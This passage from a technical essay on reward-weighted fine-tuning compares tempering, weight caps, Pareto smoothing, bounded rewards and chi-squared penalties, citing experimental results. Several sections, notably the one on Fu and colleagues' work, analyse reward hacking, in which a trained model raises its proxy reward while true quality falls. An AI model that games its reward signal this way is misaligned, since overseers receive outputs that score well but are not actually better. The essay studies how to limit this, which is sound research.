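If each step samples new completions, a few steps can replace a very large batch. When rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, tilting moves their mean but doesn't change their spread, so a step of size h has an ESS fraction of exp(−h²σ²) wherever it starts. Steps of 0.83/σ keep the ESS at half the batch, and the full tilt then takes about 1.2σ/β steps. A single step would need about exp(σ²/2β²) completions per prompt. At σ/β = 3, four steps replace a batch of about 90. At σ/β = 6, eight steps of 64 completions each, 512 in total, replace a batch of 66 million. The limit of log N nats per batch still holds for each step separately.

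These figures assume the model fits every intermediate distribution exactly. With small groups, the normalised weights are biased towards the current model, so each step tilts the model somewhat less than intended and the sum of the steps overstates the total tilt.

### Choosing the step from the effective sample size

The trainer can set the step size automatically by fixing the lowest acceptable ESS fraction, κ. For a single prompt, the procedure is:

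1. Draw N completions from the current model and score them.
2. Compute the ESS for the whole remaining tilt. If it is at least κN, take the remaining tilt in one step.
3. Otherwise, try half the remaining tilt. If the ESS is above κN, try a larger step, and if it is below, try a smaller one. Halve the search interval each time until the ESS is close to κN.
4. Train on the completions with weights exp(hr), where h is the step found.
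5. Repeat with new completions until the steps add up to 1/β.

The bisection search in step 3 works because ESS never rises as the exponent grows. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) prove this for any positive weights in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*. The derivative of log ESS with respect to the exponent α is twice the difference between the average log-weight under the normalised weights at exponent α and the same average at 2α. The average at 2α is always at least as large, so the derivative is never positive. Halving the search interval twenty-four times locates the exponent to within about a ten-millionth, without further calls to either model.

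For the batch of eight, κ = 0.5 sets a target ESS of 4. An exponent of 0.5 gives 5.8, which is too high, and 0.75 gives 3.9, which is too low, so the search ends at about 0.73. The outlier then has 45 per cent of the weight, close to the maximum of 46 per cent that one of eight completions can have at an ESS of 4. If the reward model has overrated that completion, almost half the weight in the first training step is still misplaced. Raising κ to 0.85 lowers the exponent to 0.37 and the outlier's share to 26 per cent, but the full tilt then takes more steps.

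When a batch contains many prompts, the trainer can give each prompt its own step size or use one for all of them. With separate step sizes, the prompts reach the full tilt at different times, and the trainer has to record how far each has come. A shared step size is simpler, but it should depend on the prompts with the lowest ESS, because the ESS of the whole batch can be high even when the weights for a few prompts have collapsed.

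The rule also fails when the best answer is missing from the batch. In the earlier example, an excellent answer appears once in a thousand attempts. Most batches of 64 don't contain it, so all their answers have equal weights at every exponent. The procedure then takes the whole tilt in one step and stops, leaving the model unchanged. If the answer appears once, the rule at κ = 0.5 gives a step of 0.23, and the answer gets 14 per cent of the weight, compared with 99.7 per cent without tempering. If the model learns this proportion, the next batch should contain about nine answers of the same kind, probably in different words.

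Another weakness is that the weight exp(hr) is correct only if the model has reached the previous target. Otherwise, the exact weight also includes a correction factor, π₀(x) exp(ar(x)) / πθ(x), where πθ is the current model. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, suggest such corrections and the use of ESS to guide step size. Finding the probability of a sample takes a lot of computation for their models. It takes little for ordinary language models, but small errors in token probabilities multiply over a long completion. The corrected weights can therefore collapse even when exp(hr) varies little between samples.

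### Bickel's doubt and the later proof

Bickel, Li and Bengtsson proved that particle filters collapse in high dimensions and showed that a fixed exponent doesn't prevent it. Staged tempering, which uses a sequence of intermediate distributions, was already known at the time, but they conjectured that truly high-dimensional systems would need a "prohibitively large" number of steps.

In *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions*, Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011) quoted this conjecture and set out to test it mathematically. Their algorithm starts with particles drawn from a flattened version of the target, whose density is the target density raised to a small fixed power. It then increases the power to 1 in equal steps. At each step it updates the particles' weights, then moves every particle with a Markov chain that leaves the current distribution unchanged.

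They proved that about d steps are enough for a problem with d dimensions. With a fixed number of particles N, the ESS then settles at a random value between 1 and N as d grows, instead of collapsing. Each step takes work proportional to d for each particle, so the total work grows like Nd², whereas a single reweighting needs a number of particles that grows exponentially with d. Resampling a few times raises the ESS further, and the number of times doesn't have to grow with d. For quantities that involve a fixed number of dimensions, the error shrinks like 1/√N, and this rate doesn't worsen with d.

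A short variance calculation shows why the number of steps should grow in proportion to d. Suppose each dimension adds s² to the variance of the log-weight when the algorithm takes the full tilt at once, for a total of ds². If the algorithm divides the tilt into p equal steps, each step's log-weight is p times smaller, so its variance is about ds²/p². If the particles move far enough between steps to make the steps almost independent, the variances add up to about ds²/p, which stays constant when p grows in proportion to d. Beskos and colleagues proved that the ESS approaches N if p grows faster than d, and that the weights collapse if p grows more slowly.

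The calculation also explains why the Gaussian estimate for fine-tuning requires fewer steps. The algorithm of Beskos and colleagues carries its weights from step to step between resamplings, so the variances from those steps add up. Fine-tuning starts each step with new, equally weighted completions, so only the variance within a step, ds²/p², matters. About √d steps keep that variance constant as d grows. This agrees with the estimate of 1.2σ/β steps, because σ²/β² takes the place of ds².

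The proof requires the dimensions to be independent and identically distributed, and the Markov chain to move each one separately and mix quickly at every temperature. Beskos and colleagues assumed independence for mathematical convenience and expected similar behaviour in more general problems. They studied a fixed target and left filters that track a changing state to further research. Their result therefore disproves the conjecture for a class of static problems, but not for every particle filter.

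Fine-tuning meets none of these conditions exactly. The tokens of a text depend on one another, and a training run replaces the Markov chain. A training run that fits its target badly introduces error, whereas a Markov chain that leaves its target distribution unchanged doesn't, even if it barely moves. So the theorem supports the idea that intermediate steps can avoid exponential growth in computation, but we can't use it to calculate how many steps a language model needs.

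### Training a model in stages

Several recent methods train a generative model through intermediate tilts. Potaptchik and colleagues worked with flow-matching models and derived how the learned velocity field b must change as the inverse temperature a increases:

∂b(x)/∂a = Cov(velocity of the path through x, final reward)

The covariance is over all the paths that pass through the partly formed sample x. If paths moving in some direction tend to end with higher rewards, the velocity shifts in that direction. A small step can use this formula directly, with an error that depends on the step size. The main method, Implicit Tilt Matching, avoids this error by using the full factor exp(hr), but its weights still become noisy when h is large.

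Potaptchik and colleagues say that incomplete training also adds error, because a model that misses one intermediate target starts the next step from the wrong distribution. They tested the method on simulated systems of 13 particles with a known energy function. Measured against the exact target, the trained model's samples had an ESS of 51 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method with a reported value. A more faithful fit is better here because the energy function defines the target.

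In *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025) developed a very similar method at the same time. They divided the tilt into 20, 50, 100 or 200 equal steps and used the covariance formula at each one. They tested the method on a two-dimensional distribution with two clusters, which the full tilt moves up by 2 units.

| Number of steps | Squared error of the mean | Negative log-likelihood | Sampling and training time (seconds) |
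|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 6.48 | 63 |
| 50 | 2.20 | 6.94 | 157 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 7.23 | 332 |
| 200 | 1.59 | 6.34 | 645 |

Ten times as many steps took ten times as long and barely improved the fit. Pachebat and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the target, but these errors are large for a shift of 2 units. The starting model's negative log-likelihood on its own distribution was 3.28, and an equally good fit to the target would score about the same, because the target has exactly the same shape. Training errors probably mattered more than step size. The example also has little need for tempering: the full tilt has a KL divergence of 4 nats from the starting distribution, so by the earlier criterion about 55 samples would be enough for a single step.

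### How large a step works best

Chen and colleagues' Discrete Tilt Matching applies staged tilting to diffusion language models. At each stage, a frozen copy of the model generates completions, and a second copy trains on them with weights exp(hr). The trainer periodically replaces some of the stored completions with new ones from the frozen copy. When the stage ends, the trained copy becomes the new frozen copy.

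Small steps make training noisier. If hr is 0.1, the weight exp(hr) is 1.105, so the model mostly trains to imitate its own samples. The gradient from this imitation cancels on average but adds noise in a finite batch, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out for groups with mild weights. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise with a control variate, a term that changes the variance of an estimate without changing its average. At each masked position, they replace one unit of the weight on the sampled word with the frozen model's full distribution over words. At the start of a stage, this distribution matches the trained copy's, so it contributes no gradient. Only the remaining weight, exp(hr) − 1 = 0.105, applies to the sampled word. If the reward is below zero, the remaining weight is negative and training lowers that word's probability.

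One experiment tested the control variate and the step size on a small model that had to find a path through a fixed 41-by-41 maze. The reward was higher for paths that stayed away from the centre, and invalid paths scored −0.4. All runs used the same amount of computation, with a step of either 2.5 or 7.5. A valid path with a reward of 0.5 weighs about 9.5 times as much as an invalid one with the smaller step, and about 850 times as much with the larger. With the control variate and the smaller step, the model wrote more valid paths, earned higher rewards and covered more of the maze. Without the control variate, or with the larger step, most of its paths were nearly identical.

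A larger test used LLaDA-8B-Instruct on Countdown number puzzles. Chen and colleagues compared steps of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12, using the same amount of computation for each. A step of 6 worked best, and they saw no instability from the weights at any setting. They suggest that small steps let errors from incomplete training accumulate, while large ones set a target too far from the current model.

The rewards in this test may explain why the weights caused no trouble. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0, or 0.1 if it uses the right numbers. All correct answers therefore get equal weight, however large the step. The starting model's test accuracy was 17 per cent. If that share of completions is correct and all wrong answers score 0, the ESS in a large batch is 60 per cent for a step of 1.5, 26 per cent for 3, and 17 per cent for both 6 and 12. With a reward model that gives each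 completion a different score, the ESS keeps falling as the step grows, so the best step on Countdown is weak evidence about the best step for such a model.

The tilt at each step was also large. An exact tilt of 6 would raise the share of correct answers on a prompt from 17 to 99 per cent in one stage. The final model reached 81 per cent on the whole test set, so it must have fallen well short of its nominal targets. Training, rather than the strength of the tilt, seems to have been the main limit.

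The method still did well on puzzles. It scored 81 per cent on Countdown, against 71 for SPG, the strongest earlier method tested, and 99 per cent on small Sudoku puzzles, against SPG's 94. On two sets of mathematics problems it scored higher than the starting model but lower than SPG. Chen and colleagues also looked at Countdown problems that require multiplication or division, which the starting model rarely solved. The new method's accuracy on these rose from 1.95 to 2.78 per cent, while SPG's fell to zero. These percentages are too low to show much about variety, but they fit the pattern in the maze.

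### Tempering policy-ratio weights

Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization also uses the bisection rule, but to temper policy ratios, the weights that correct for completions generated by an older model. For each prompt, it raises the ratios of eight completions to the largest power, up to 1, that keeps their ESS at 85 per cent or more. No completion can then hold more than 26 per cent of the total weight.

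A tempered ratio corrects only part of the difference between the two models. With exponent α, the weighted completions represent a distribution proportional to πθ^α μ^(1−α), where μ is the older model and πθ the current one. An exponent of 1 gives the current model, and 0 gives the older one. The method stops at this intermediate distribution instead of continuing to the current model, which reduces noise but changes the target. Where the ratios are already even, the exponent is 1 and the target remains the current model.

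Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained two models on competition mathematics, using completions from versions of each model up to 32 updates old. The next table gives average accuracy on five test sets, with 16 attempts per problem and three training runs per method.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
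| Tempering to a target ESS | 44.4% | 18.5% |

M2PO gives zero weight to the most mismatched tokens, and GEPO divides each completion's probability by an average for its group. In the runs on Qwen, M2PO's accuracy peaked and then declined, and GEPO's dropped sharply at around steps 200 and 450. Tempering avoided both the decline and the drops. But the comparison has no run with a fixed exponent, so the gain may come from tempering in general rather than from adapting the exponent to the ESS. The ratios were also approximate, because the sampler excluded unlikely tokens and the recorded probabilities did not account for this.

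The reward came from a program that checks answers, so these results don't show how the method would respond to a faulty reward model. A trainer could apply the same rule to reward weights, which would give each prompt its own permanent temperature, highest where one completion scores far above the rest. This would limit the influence of an overrated outlier, but it would limit the influence of a rare excellent answer just as much.

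### Tempering while an image forms

Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) applies tempering during generation, without changing the image model. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes it as a particle method whose particles are partly formed images. At each stage, the algorithm predicts the finished image from each particle and weights the particle according to exp(λr/β), where r is the predicted image's reward. λ increases to 1 as the image forms, so early predictions have less influence and the final target is still the tilted distribution.

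The DAS paper claims that the method reduces reward over-optimisation. This can mean that training pushes a model past the tilted distribution, or that the tilted distribution itself favours images the reward model overrates. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in fine-tuned image models to reverse-KL training, which tends to concentrate on a few outputs, and to unreliable gradients from the reward model. Better sampling can help with overshooting and lost variety, but it can't correct a wrong reward score in the final target.

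Oh and colleagues argue that DAS also has trouble reaching its target when high rewards are rare. If a fraction ε of the initial noise leads to high-reward images, and those rewards are high enough, the target's KL divergence from the starting noise is at least of order log(1/ε). The number of particles needed then grows at least as fast as a power of 1/ε. Intermediate stages can in principle reduce this number, but a real run has a limited number of them, and nobody knows the best sequence of temperatures.

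Their own method runs several Markov chains on the initial noise, each at a different temperature. Chains at high temperatures explore widely, and the one at the lowest temperature keeps high-reward states. The algorithm periodically proposes swapping the states of two neighbouring chains. It always accepts the swap if the hotter chain has the higher reward, and otherwise accepts with a probability that falls as the difference in reward grows. This helps the search find rare images, but an image that the reward model overrates moves to the coldest chain as easily as a good one.

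### Does a more faithful tilt learn more of the reward's errors?

The main objection to staged tempering is that it removes a sampling limit that can protect the model. When one batch is too small for the chosen temperature, training can't reach the most extreme scores, which is an advantage if those scores are mostly errors.

The earlier example, in which half the answers are correct but wrong answers' scores vary more, shows how much this can matter. If the model fits each intermediate distribution exactly, staged tempering to β = 0.2 takes it through the following points.

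| Temperature reached | Correct answers | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 0.625 | 83% | 3.6 |
| 0.31 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 11.2 |

The bisection rule at κ = 0.5 would complete this route in nine steps, and the ESS in a large batch would never fall below half. The proxy reward would rise throughout, so neither measure would show that anything was wrong. Nine steps of 64 completions use 576 in total. If the trainer instead drew all 576 from the starting model and kept the highest-scoring one, it would usually be correct. A wrong answer becomes more likely than a correct one to score highest only at roughly 50,000 draws. The earlier estimate of 3,000 came from an approximation that overstates the top scores in a batch. The damage comes from drawing each batch from a model already tilted towards high scores. The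 final target is 29 nats from the starting model, while one batch of 64 can move training by at most 4.2 nats.

With independent Gaussian errors, staged tempering has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with equal standard deviations of 1 and β = 0.5, the exact tilt raises the average true reward by 2, and staged tempering achieves this gain in about four steps. Training on a single batch of 64 raises the average by at most 1.7. So the objection holds when errors are larger or more variable among bad answers, but not when they are light-tailed and unrelated to quality.

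Sampling new completions may also correct some errors that a single batch would not. If a completion scores high because of an accident of wording, the updated model will probably write variants of it, and many of these should score lower. This works only if the network learns the general approach instead of the exact text. It would not correct a reward that favors long answers or invented details, because the variants would share those features.

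Most of the experiments on staged tempering can't settle the matter, because the rewards in the particle systems, the two-dimensional example, the maze and the puzzles were correct by definition. The closest evidence is a test by Potaptchik and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They trained it with ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, as the reward, and also measured scores not used in training: HPSv2, another preference model; CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt; and DreamSim, which measures variety.

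| Model | ImageReward (used in training) | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | DreamSim variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 0.257 | 0.275 | 0.385 |
| Tilt Matching | 0.45 | 0.266 | 0.279 | 0.338 |
| Adjoint matching | 0.22 | 0.258 | 0.275 | 0.383 |
| Adjoint matching, reward × 100 | 0.79 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.336 |

Under Tilt Matching, both outside scores rose slightly and variety fell by 12 per cent. This is mild evidence that the model did more than exploit errors in ImageReward, but the outside scores are also proxies and may share those errors. The comparison also doesn't include a model that took the same tilt in one step, so it doesn't show whether the stages increased or reduced exploitation.

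The table also suggests that a nominal temperature is a poor guide to how far a model has moved. When the reward was not multiplied, Tilt Matching had the same target distribution as adjoint matching, which trains on the gradient of the reward. Adjoint matching scored 0.22 on ImageReward and Tilt Matching scored 0.45, so unless the difference is noise, at least one of them did not reach that distribution.

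A direct test would compare a one-step run and a staged run with the same final temperature and the same total number of completions, with people judging the results. The staged run has an advantage because it produces a model at every intermediate temperature. People can judge new completions from each model, and the trainer can stop when their ratings stop improving, even if the proxy reward is still rising. In the example with right and wrong answers, the trainer would stop at a temperature of about 0.6 instead of the planned 0.2.

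## Capping, smoothing and reshaping the weights

Tempering makes every weight less extreme, including those of completions whose scores are probably right. A trainer who mainly distrusts the highest scores can instead cap the reward weights at a value c and leave the weights below c unchanged.

### A cap on the weight is a ceiling on the reward

The exponential always increases with the reward, so

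min(exp(r/β), c) = exp(min(r, β log c)/β)

Capping the weight at c is the same as capping the reward at β log c, so training with capped weights exactly targets the tilted distribution for the capped reward. Completions below the cap have the same relative probabilities as in the original target. Those above it all get the same weight, so they keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. This holds if the trainer caps the weights before normalising them. If it normalises first, the reward cap depends on the rest of the batch.

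In the earlier batch of eight completions at β = 1, a cap of 3.32 gives the top completion, which scored 3, the same weight as the second-highest, which scored 1.2. The next table compares this cap with two forms of tempering. The last two columns give the weighted average true reward, first if every score is right and then if the top completion has a true reward of 0.

| Weights | ESS | Top completion's share | All scores right | Top score wrong |
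|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no cap | 2.56 | 60% | 2.09 | 0.28 |
| Tempered with exponent 0.73 | 4.0 | 45% | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| Tempered to β = 4.3 | 7.6 | 20% | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| β = 1, rewards capped at 1.2 | 6.86 | 20% | 1.17 | 0.56 |

Tempering has to raise the temperature β to 4.3 to cut the top completion's share of the total weight to 20 per cent. The completion that scored 1.2 then weighs only 1.3 times as much as the one that scored 0, compared with 3.3 times under the cap. The cap limits the outlier while preserving the relative weights of the other completions. It would also give the outlier the same weight if it scored 30 instead of 3, whereas tempering at β = 4.3 would give a completion that scored 30 about 99 per cent of the total.

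If the outlier really is excellent, the cap lowers the average true reward from 2.09 to 1.17, not far above the 0.86 that equal weights would give.

In large batches with Gaussian rewards, capping rewards at two standard deviations above the mean affects only 2.3 per cent of completions. At σ = β, the cap raises the ESS fraction from 37 to 49 per cent and lowers the average gain in reward from 1 to 0.89 standard deviations. At σ = 2β, the ESS fraction rises from 2 to 18 per cent and the gain falls from 2 to 1.5. A cap reduces variance, and it limits reward errors if they are rare and large. It does little about errors that many completions share, because only a cap low enough to erase most differences in reward would remove them.

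### How high to set the cap

Statisticians usually cap weights to reduce variance. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, studied how to use past records to learn rules for assigning treatments. The standard estimate of a rule's value divides by the probability that a person received the treatment the rule prescribes, so rarely used treatments get very large weights. In their toy example, the estimates were so noisy that a learner would choose the worse of two rules 36.5 per cent of the time. When a weight exceeds a threshold, their estimator drops the weighted correction and uses only a model's prediction of the outcome. They derive a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

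A cap chosen this way should rise with the amount of data, because more data reduces the variance but does not reduce the bias from the cap. A simple rule that also raises the cap as data grows is to set it at √N times the average weight. For the batch of eight at β = 1, this gives a cap of 11.8, which leaves the top completion with 47 per cent of the weight.

Such rules make sense if the weights are correct and the only problem is sampling noise. Sampling more completions doesn't correct errors in the reward model, so a cap meant to limit their effect has to stay in place however large the batch becomes. The trainer has to set that cap from evidence about the reward model, for example by asking people to rate completions at several score levels and placing the cap where higher scores stop predicting better ratings.

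For policy-ratio weights, the same operation is called truncated importance sampling. It replaces the ratio of the current model πθ to the generating model μ with min(πθ/μ, c), so the weighted completions represent a distribution proportional to min(πθ, cμ). *Stable Asynchrony* compared caps of 2 and 8 while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with completions up to 12 updates old. A cap of 8 on the ratio for the whole completion delayed collapse longest but did not reliably prevent it. Discarding completions above the threshold instead of capping their ratios worked badly, because at both thresholds it could remove almost the whole batch.

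### Pareto smoothing and its diagnostic

A cap gives all the largest weights the same value. Pareto smoothing, from the 2015 paper *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, keeps them in order but makes them less erratic. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of tail shapes, to roughly the largest fifth of the weights. It then replaces each of those weights with the value expected for its rank under the fitted distribution.

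The fit also gives a shape parameter k, which measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have a finite variance if k is below 1/2 and a finite average if k is below 1. In practice, users treat an estimate as unreliable when k exceeds about 0.7.

For reward weights, k has a direct connection to the temperature. Suppose high rewards become rarer like exp(−r/s). A weight exceeds x when the reward exceeds β log x, and the chance of that falls like x^(−β/s). This is a Pareto tail with

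k = s/β

So k reaches 1/2 at β = 2s, the limit given earlier for a finite variance, and 0.7 at about β = 1.4s. With Gaussian rewards the true k is zero at every temperature, but under a strong tilt the weights in a realistically sized batch can look heavy-tailed and give a high estimate of k. This high estimate is still a useful warning that the batch is too small for the tilt.

The fit needs more completions than most training groups contain. A fifth of the weights is only one or two in a group of eight completions and about 13 in a group of 64, which is still few for estimating a tail. A trainer could instead generate a thousand completions for a handful of prompts before training and use k to check whether the planned temperature is reasonable.

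Pareto smoothing mainly reduces variance, since it treats the largest weights as noisy draws from a real tail. It will usually shrink a single outlier far above the rest. But if the reward model overrates a whole group of completions, their weights shape the fitted tail, and smoothing keeps most of their influence. A high k shows that a few top scores dominate, but not whether those scores are right.

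### Clipping in advantage-weighted methods

In advantage-weighted regression, capping the weights at c has the same effect as capping returns at b + β log c, where b is the baseline and β is the temperature. The same cap can therefore be strict at one temperature and loose at another. For example, a cap of 20 affects any attempt that beats the baseline by more than 0.15 when β = 0.05, but only attempts that beat it by more than 3 when β = 1.

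Clipping the gradient also limits large updates, but it isn't equivalent to capping the weights. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weight and the action can't both be recovered from the gradient of this loss. A large gradient can come from a large weight or from an action that the policy considered unlikely, so clipping also shrinks updates from unlikely actions with ordinary weights. Clipping the average gradient of a batch shortens the step but leaves an outlier's share of it unchanged.

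Some methods for robots drop the exponential. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a reward model predicts how much each short sequence of actions advances the task. The weight rises linearly with this predicted gain, from 0 at two standard deviations below the batch average to 1 at two standard deviations above it, and stays at 0 or 1 beyond those points. An average sequence has a weight of 0.5, so an overrated one can count at most twice as much. For roughly Gaussian gains, the ESS is about 80 per cent of the batch. By comparison, Larchenko limited advantages for the clothes-folding robot to between −2 and 2 before exponentiating them, which allowed weights to differ by a factor of 55.

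A straight line this gentle also does little to remove poor data. If gains are Gaussian, only about 2 per cent of sequences get no weight, and a sequence one standard deviation below average still gets half the average weight. Mao and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as filtering out actions that set the task back. Their robot succeeded in 99.4 per cent of attempts at a long towel-folding task after training on 972 recorded episodes. The system also included a new reward model and a new way to label the data, so this success rate is weak evidence for the effect of the weights alone.

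### When large weights are not the problem

A cap can raise the ESS only if a few large weights are lowering it. Li's August 2026 benchmark, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, shows what happens when they are not. Li used records of past decisions to estimate what an organisation would gain by treating a chosen fraction of people, such as the customers most likely to respond to an offer. Each record's weight was one divided by the probability of the past decision if that decision matched the rule under test, and zero otherwise. Li kept every such probability at 0.02 or above, so no weight could exceed 50.

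Caps of 50 and 10 left the average error unchanged to within 0.0001. A cap of 5 raised it by 0.0005 and raised the 99th percentile of the error from 0.078 to 0.085. In the benchmark's main test, even when past decisions followed scores most closely, the largest weight was typically only about 5 and the ESS was about 56 per cent of the records. Li concludes that many moderately large weights, rather than a few huge ones, lowered the ESS. Records with zero weight also lower it, and capping the large weights leaves those records at zero.

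To address the objection that these tests had no extreme weights to cap, Li repeated them with past decisions unrelated to the rule. The largest weights reached 50, but the median change in error from clipping was still zero. Clipping helped only after Li lowered the minimum probability to 0.005, which allowed weights of up to 200 , and it then cut the median error from 0.111 to 0.090. The benchmark tests estimation, so it doesn't show how clipping affects a trained model.

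Right-or-wrong rewards create the same situation in fine-tuning. If half the answers are correct and β is 0.1, each correct answer weighs about 22,000 times as much as a wrong one, and the ESS is half the batch. Capping the weights at 100 raises the ESS only to 51 per cent. A cap of 5 raises it to 69 per cent, but gives the wrong answers a sixth of the total weight. The low ESS was harmless because it only reflected that half the answers were wrong.

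### Keeping only the top samples

Some trainers replace the exponential weights with equal weights for the best k of N completions and zero for the rest. The ESS is then exactly k, and each kept completion has 1/k of the total weight. A completion's score affects only whether it is kept.

For large batches, keeping a fixed fraction of completions also limits the effect of reward errors. Keeping the top quarter multiplies a completion's probability by at most four, so by the earlier bound, the average error among the kept completions is at most twice the root-mean-square error on ordinary ones. This limit no longer holds if the trainer keeps the best four from ever larger groups. The ESS stays at four, but the selection moves further into the tail, where the errors may be. Selection also discards the difference between a completion that barely passed and one that was far better.

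### Bounded rewards

A smooth function can limit high scores without an abrupt ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward, which compares each completion's score with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

new reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

This is the sigmoid function. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and the formula gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. With several references, the method averages these probabilities. The result lies between 0 and 1 and changes fastest when the two answers score about the same.

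If we use this reward in exponential weights, no completion can have more than exp(1/β) times the weight of another. The sigmoid's slope at its centre is 1/4, so a temperature of 0.25 treats small differences near the reference roughly as β = 1 did before. At that temperature, with a reference score of 0.6, the top completion in the batch of eight has 42 per cent of the weight and the ESS is 4.3. Its share could not exceed 51 per cent, however high its score. The sigmoid therefore reduces variance and limits the effect of reward errors, although it limits this outlier's weight less than a ceiling at 1.2 does.

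Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and did not test exponential weights. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. With ordinary rewards, the proxy reward kept rising while the trained model's win rate fell. Capping the reward at a fixed value, such as 5.0, reduced this reward hacking. Preference As Reward had the highest win rate at the end of training, and it scored at least 5 percentage points above the competing methods on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

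Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not stop reward hacking, probably because both limits rise with the scores during training, so a completion can always get a larger weight by scoring above the recent average. A fixed ceiling avoids this because once nearly all completions have reached it, their weights are equal and further rounds have little left to reinforce.

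The paper proves two theorems about variance. One bounds the variance of the total reward when each individual reward is bounded. The other assumes that feedback is a random yes or no, with the sigmoid as the probability of yes, and shows that training on this probability gives a less noisy gradient than any other unbiased reward. Neither theorem shows whether the reward model's preferences are right. Fu and colleagues say that reward hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough, and that the benefit is a longer period in which the trainer can safely stop.

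### Grouping scores that are nearly equal

Low temperatures exaggerate small differences between scores. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than an equally good one gets 7.4 times its weight. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that this can lead to bad policies. They prove that even a seemingly perfect reward model can have this fault. Reward models are usually tested for accuracy, but they propose separately measuring how well a model distinguishes better answers from worse ones and how well it avoids distinguishing between equally good ones.

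Their remedy sorts scores into groups and gives every answer in a group the same reward. It forms the groups using Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the reward model's network to show how much a score depends on the network's details. The method works with any neural reward model and needs no further training. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, grouped rewards led to less reward hacking and better policies than the original scores.

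In reward-weighted fine-tuning, grouping scores would reduce both variance and the effect of small errors. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the ESS of a large batch at β = 0.1 is 37 per cent of N. If all the scores fall into one group, the ESS rises to 100 per cent of N, and training no longer favours answers that scored higher by chance.

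Grouping does not correct large scoring errors, because a completion that scores far above the others forms its own group and keeps its weight. A trainer worried about outliers therefore still needs a cap. Dropout may also fail to reveal an error that all versions of the network share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Chi-squared regularisation

Exponential weights come from penalising the KL divergence, so a different penalty gives different weights. The chi-squared penalty replaces KL with half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the starting model. The objective is then

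E[r(x)] − (β/2) Σ π₀(x) (π(x)/π₀(x) − 1)², with x drawn from π

At the optimum, any completion with positive probability satisfies r(x) − β(π(x)/π₀(x) − 1) = constant. Solving for the ratio gives

π(x)/π₀(x) = max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A completion that scores below λ gets no weight, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. To find λ for a batch, the trainer sorts the scores and adjusts the threshold until the weights average 1.

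For the batch of eight at β = 1, λ is −0.14, the top completion has 39 per cent of the weight, and the ESS is 4.5. Linear weights can still collapse, because the threshold rises as β falls. In this batch, the top completion has all the weight once β is below 0.225. Since β multiplies a different penalty here, the same value of β doesn't produce the same strength of tilt as in exponential weighting.

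A fairer comparison holds the ESS fixed. In a large batch, the ESS fraction depends only on χ², so linear weights give the highest average proxy reward for any given ESS fraction. The next table shows this for Gaussian rewards at an ESS fraction of 25 per cent.

| Weight function | Gain in average reward (standard deviations) | Weight of a completion 4 standard deviations above the mean (average weight = 1) |
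|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.18 | 56 |
| Linear above a threshold | 1.40 | 13 |
| Equal weights for the top quarter | 1.27 | 4 |

Exponential weights achieve a given reward with the smallest KL divergence, but they do so by giving much more weight to extreme scores.

Penalising χ² also limits the effect of reward errors. The earlier bound on the average error after reweighting grows with χ², so the method penalises a tilt for the worst average error it could cause. This is why the approach is called pessimistic.

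The two penalties can give very different results. In the earlier example where the reward model overrates one bad completion in a thousand, exponential weights at β = 0.1 put 96 per cent of the probability on the bad completions, while linear weights put 1.1 per cent on them. Linear weights would also put only 1.1 per cent on the rare completions if they were truly excellent.

### How much pessimism can guarantee

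*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N with chi-squared regularisation as ways to choose among a model's answers, without training it, when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary completions and R the largest possible reward. The theorems concern regret, which is how far a method's average true reward falls below that of some better distribution. The better distribution's coverage C is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the starting model, or N/ESS in a large batch. A high C means the starting model rarely writes the answers that the better distribution favours.

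They first prove that no method can do better than a regret of ε√C/4 in the worst case. Best-of-N has a regret of at most about

R C log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

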